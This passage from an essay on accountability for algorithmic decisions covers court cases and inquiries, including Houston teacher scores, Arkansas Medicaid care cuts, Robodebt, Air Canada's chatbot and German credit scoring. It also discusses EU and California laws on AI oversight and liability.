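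The district argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. The judge replied that it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer would feel free to ignore the number the district used to define ineffective teachers. When the district also cited SAS's trade secrets, the judge agreed that SAS could keep its formula secret but said the district would then have to stop using it for such decisions. Responsibility therefore stayed with the district, even though it understood the formula no better than the teachers did.

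The same judge rejected the claim that the scores measured effectiveness so poorly that using them was irrational. The Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with effectiveness, if effectiveness means raising test results. So a government may use a formula that leaves out a great deal, as long as people who could lose their jobs can check the calculation.

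The two sides settled that October, before trial. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on the scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

Rubel and colleagues count Houston as a case of agency laundering. They argue that the district told teachers they were losing their jobs for being ineffective when this was probably untrue, whereas the judge found only that teachers couldn't check the claim.

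Rubel and colleagues contrast Houston with the case of Eric Loomis. A Wisconsin judge cited a secret risk score when sentencing him, but also relied on conduct Loomis had admitted and on his behavior under earlier supervision. Loomis couldn't inspect the formula, but he knew that a judge had made the decision, and he could dispute the judge's other reasons.

### Home care in Arkansas

Until 2016, nurses decided how many hours of home care disabled people in Arkansas received through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. The state then gave this decision to an algorithm. Almost half of the people in the programme lost hours, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit noted in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022). One of them was Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, bedridden and fed through a tube. Her care fell from 46 hours a week to 35, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas'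 *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016). Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who represented her, recalls the nurses saying it was the computer, not them.

The nurses were telling the truth, since they could no longer set the hours. Their employer, the Arkansas Department of Human Services, pointed to the federal government. Its *Court Ordered Information* explains that the federal government approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an "objective tool". A federal official gave this some support during the court fight over the algorithm. She wrote that Arkansas could not go back to letting nurses set the hours because her agency would not approve anything so subjective, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports. But the state still decided how many hours the tool would give each category of patient.

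The state also failed to notice that its software was wrong. The lawsuit revealed that a contractor had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems, and had made a coding error that affected people with cerebral palsy. State lawyers learned of the mistake in Jacobs's case only after one of the algorithm's designers worked through her file during a hearing. Nobody at the agency had chosen these omissions, and an ordinary recipient had little hope of finding them when the agency itself had not.

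In November 2016 a federal judge ruled that the agency had not properly told people why their care was changing. The ruling left the algorithm in place but required the agency to explain each reduction in plain terms, with specific references to its method and the person's health.

Other recipients challenged how the state had adopted the algorithm. They said the switch had cut their hours by an average of 43%, and in 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting their care, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In May 2018 a lower court found that the agency had never given the public notice required for a new rule, and barred it from using the algorithm until it did. A week later the judge held the agency in contempt for breaking that order, as Davis reports in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*.

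Neither the federal ruling on notices nor the state ruling on rule-making decided how many hours of care anyone needed. A court doesn't need to know anything about nursing to order an agency to explain itself or to consult the public before changing a rule. But the agency can obey such an order and then make the same cut with a better explanation.

### Suing officials by name

The next Arkansas case came closer to holding individuals responsible. In 2019 the agency adopted another assessment tool, under which one woman lost her care and two other people had theirs reduced. All three appealed in time and asked to keep their care until a hearing, as the law allowed. The agency cut it anyway, for two to three months, and later called this a mistake. Legal Aid says it had warned the agency about the same problem at least 18 times since 2016.

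American states are mostly immune from claims for damages, so the three plaintiffs sued senior officials, five of them personally. Such officials are also immune unless they violate a clearly established right that a reasonable person would have known about. The plaintiff must show that the official took part in creating, applying or interpreting the unlawful policy, or caused the violation by failing to supervise or train staff. It is not enough that someone below the official broke the law. The court must also consider how much authority each official had over what happened.

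These rules closely resemble the knowledge and control conditions for blame. They would spare a nurse who could not change anything, and they direct attention to the people who ran the system.

The Eighth Circuit let the claims proceed in December 2022, but at that stage it had to assume that what the three plaintiffs said was true. One plaintiff said the fault lay with the people who made the policy, not necessarily with the nurses. The parties settled before any court decided whether he was right about the five officials. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023) puts the settlement at $460,000, including legal costs, and lists new notices, staff training and appeal procedures for a programme of about 11,000 people.

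### Indiana blames the assessors

Ten years after staff in Arkansas blamed the computer, an agency in Indiana blamed its staff. From January 2026 its case managers used an assessment tool from interRAI, the research group behind Arkansas's first algorithm, to decide who qualified for support at home. Refusals rose from under 1% to 6%, according to Indiana Public Media's *Lawmakers want transparency in Medicaid waiver denials* (2026). The state responded to suspicions about AI by saying that humans make the final decision. It also argued that a process that approved more than 99% of people should be questioned, and that the right approval rate was closer to 90%.

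At the end of August the agency quietly paused its decisions. It said case managers had done the assessments inconsistently and that it remained "fully confident" in the tool, according to Indiana Capital Chronicle's *Indiana reviews Medicaid waiver assessments amid scrutiny of new tool* (2026). It ordered new assessments for people facing refusal, this time with specially trained assessors present, and resumed decisions in early October.

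The explanation may well be correct, because a tool that relies on interviews will give uneven results if interviewers ask questions differently. The Arc of Indiana, a disability group, agrees that the tool is not the fundamental problem. But it has asked how the agency turns the answers into a yes or a no, which case managers don't decide. If the agency has set the cutoff wrongly, better interviews won't fix it, and case managers will have taken the blame for the agency's choice.

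People in Indiana at least got a second assessment without having to win a lawsuit. Nebraska, which adopted an interRAI tool in 2025, offered appeals that seem to have achieved very little. The state says the tool helped 717 more people get services, but nearly 600 lost funding. By the end of January, 238 families had appealed to the department that made the cuts, and it had reversed none of its decisions, according to Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed*. If 2% of those decisions contained an error that the reviewers could recognise, the chance of no reversals in 238 completed appeals would be under 1%. Some appeals may still have been pending, so the department's record doesn't prove that its reviewers missed errors, but it is a good reason to find out what they look at. Legal Aid of Nebraska and other groups sued in May.

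### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on a person's income in each fortnight. From 2015 to 2019, the government's Robodebt scheme took annual incomes from tax records, spread them evenly over the year regardless of when people had earned the money, and demanded repayment from those who seemed to have received too much.

A simplified example shows how this produces a false debt. Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar the recipient earns above $150 in that fortnight.

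1. Mia earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims no benefit.
2. She loses her job and correctly claims $600 in each of the other 13 fortnights.
3. Her annual income is $26,000. Divided by 26, this is $1,000 a fortnight.
4. On that income, her benefit would have been 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = $175.
5. The system concludes that she received $425 too much, 13 times over, and asks for $5,525.

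Mia owes nothing. Averaging works for people with steady wages, but people who move in and out of work are the most likely to claim benefits for part of a year. Officials had previously done more to check such cases with employers, but under Robodebt recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with years-old payslips. When complaints mounted in early 2017, the government insisted that the system was working.

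In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. A year later it settled a class action, agreeing to pay A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds and cancelled debts. The judge who approved the settlement in 2021 called the affair shameful but did not think the evidence established that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme, Robodebt, was unlawful.

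A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, then examined what ministers and officials had known. It reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. It found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet, had failed to make an obvious inquiry about its legality and had allowed cabinet to be misled. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department running the scheme, had done nothing of substance when she received information that exposed its illegality. Morrison rejected the findings about him.

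The criticism of Morrison is that his ignorance was culpable. He was like a head of lending who never opens the list of inputs, except that his proposal affected hundreds of thousands of people.

A Royal Commission can't punish anyone, so Holmes referred people to other bodies in a sealed chapter. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times, but it could not penalise those who had left. The national anti-corruption commission declined to investigate the six people referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025 after its own inspector criticised how it had handled the matter. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million, after their lawyers reopened the class action using evidence about what officials knew.

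### Air Canada's chatbot and Germany's credit scores

Jake Moffatt booked a flight to his grandmother's funeral in 2022 after Air Canada's chatbot told him he could claim the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. The airline actually required passengers to ask before they flew. It refused the discount and argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy by following a link the chatbot had given him. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay him $812.02 in damages and fees, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025).

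In the passage that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes in *AB 316* (2025), the tribunal says the airline was "in effect" arguing that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity". This was the tribunal's summary of the argument, though the case is famous because the airline supposedly made the claim in those words. The tribunal adds that the airline never explained why it should not be liable for what the chatbot told people. It considered the chatbot just part of the company's website, and the company responsible for everything on the site.

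Responsibility was easy to assign in that case because one company owned the chatbot, set the fare and refused the refund. It is harder to assign when one firm calculates a score and another acts on it. In Germany, a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, the country's largest credit agency, to explain her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and said that its customers made the decisions. European data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing. If only the lender had made a decision, the woman could have demanded an explanation from it, but it did not know how the score worked. SCHUFA did know, but would have owed her much less.

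The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Such decisions are lawful only in limited circumstances, such as when a contract requires them, and the person usually has a right to put their side to a human and contest the result. In an Austrian case in February 2025, the Court added that people can ask which procedures and principles were applied to their data. A company that invokes trade secrets must let a court or regulator weigh them against that right.

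This is better for the person than the result in Houston, where the formula stayed secret and the teachers never learned how it had rated them. It would also help Daniel, who could insist that somebody read the doctor's letter. What counts as "strongly" is still open to argument. A bank might say that Ruth considers other things besides the score, and a court would then have to examine what she actually does.

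### A duty to oversee

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include most systems that assess credit, grade students or decide on public benefits, but the Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

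That covers several of the things Ruth needs, above all the authority to refuse. But it sets no minimum time per case and does not require that she have any information the system lacks. A bank that gave her 400 files a day could still claim to have trained and authorised her, and she or a regulator would have to argue that nobody can oversee decisions effectively at that speed.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

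### California bars one defence

California has taken a narrower approach. Under *Assembly Bill No. 316* (California Legislature, 2025), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025).

Hardly anyone seems to have used this defence. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it and cited Air Canada as one that had tried. The Assembly committee called the defence theoretical and doubted that it would work. Supporters wanted to settle the question before companies spent years testing it in court.

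The law leaves other defences open:

- Causation. A bank could argue that Daniel would have been refused even if its software had worked perfectly.
- Foreseeability. A developer could argue that no reasonable company would have expected this harm.
- Other people's fault. A developer could blame the bank for using the system badly, the bank could blame the developer, and either could say that the victim was careless.
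- Any other affirmative defence, meaning a reason why the defendant should not be liable even if the plaintiff's facts are right. An example is that the plaintiff sued too late.

Business groups had complained that an earlier version might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Lawmakers responded by listing causation, foreseeability and comparative fault in the final text as matters that defendants can still raise. This makes the law weaker than some of its supporters expected. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, written before the change, the bill was meant to prevent defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. The enacted law lets them argue this, as long as they don't claim that the machine's autonomy excuses them.

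The room AB 316 leaves for comparative fault could also matter. Some mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study spared the deployer once they could no longer blame the AI. AB 316 likewise rules out blaming the AI, but it does not specify whom a jury should blame instead.

### What people got

| Case | Money | A new decision | Reasons | A named person held to account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | None, and the teachers had not asked for any | An end to dismissals based on the scores, according to the union | No, the formula stayed secret | No |
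| Arkansas | $460,000 for three people and their lawyers | Care restored, and new appeal procedures | Clearer notices | Five officials faced personal claims, which they settled |
| Indiana | None reported | New assessments | The Arc was still asking for the method in October | No |
| Robodebt | Refunds, A$112 million and later A$475 million | Debts cancelled | A public report | Findings against ministers and officials |
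| Air Canada | $812.02 | Not needed | A published ruling | No |

Which of these remedies is most useful depends on the harm. Moffatt needed only money. Ethel Jacobs needed her hours back so that someone could feed her, and compensation two years later would have been a poor substitute. A new decision by somebody who has read the letter would help Daniel more than an apology from the head of lending.

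Only the Royal Commission said in detail which individuals had known what. It could compel people to testify, had time to question them, and was not limited to the claims one side had brought. MPs got some of the same kind of information about England's exam grades within weeks, because the regulator had written so much down. Ordinary lawsuits rarely produce this much detail, because the parties can settle once they agree on a sum, and the officials' emails may never come out.

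### Whether the law closes the gap

Supporters of laws like AB 316 tend to speak as if the responsibility gap were a legal loophole. The Assembly committee wrote that AI systems are tools, and that the only question in a lawsuit is which humans, or companies owned by humans, should be held responsible. This is often true for compensation. The tribunal could decide that Air Canada should pay without knowing who had written the chatbot's answers or whether that person had been careless.

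For the same reason, paying compensation does not settle who deserves blame, which depends on what particular people knew and could have done. Robodebt's first settlement compensated victims while a judge thought the scheme was probably a blunder. The Royal Commission's evidence about ministers and officials then completely changed how blameworthy their conduct appeared, although the averaging had been unlawful all along. That evidence also helped victims win more money, so lawyers have a practical reason to care about blame even when a government is already paying.

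Law doesn't always close the gap in compensation either. Suppose the executive who was stuck for half an hour in Matthias's learning lift sues its manufacturer for negligence in California. The manufacturer can't argue in its defence that the lift acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen such a long wait. If the jury agrees, the executive gets nothing. He would reply that the manufacturer knew the lift was bound to make some bad mistakes. The jury would then have to decide how specifically a person must foresee a harm, which philosophers also dispute.

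Strict liability would let victims recover damages without proving fault. TechNet, an industry group, feared that California's AB 316 would impose it, but the Assembly committee said the bill did not change the basis for liability. A legislature that wanted every victim of an unpredictable machine to be compensated would have to go further than California has.

None of the scoring systems in these cases was unpredictable in Matthias's sense. Anyone with Mia's payslips could have shown that averaging produced a false debt, and an engineer with access to the Arkansas software could have found that it ignored diabetes. The courts have mostly dealt with organisations that could have checked and didn't, so it is not yet clear how they would treat a deployer who made every check a careful person would make and still did harm.
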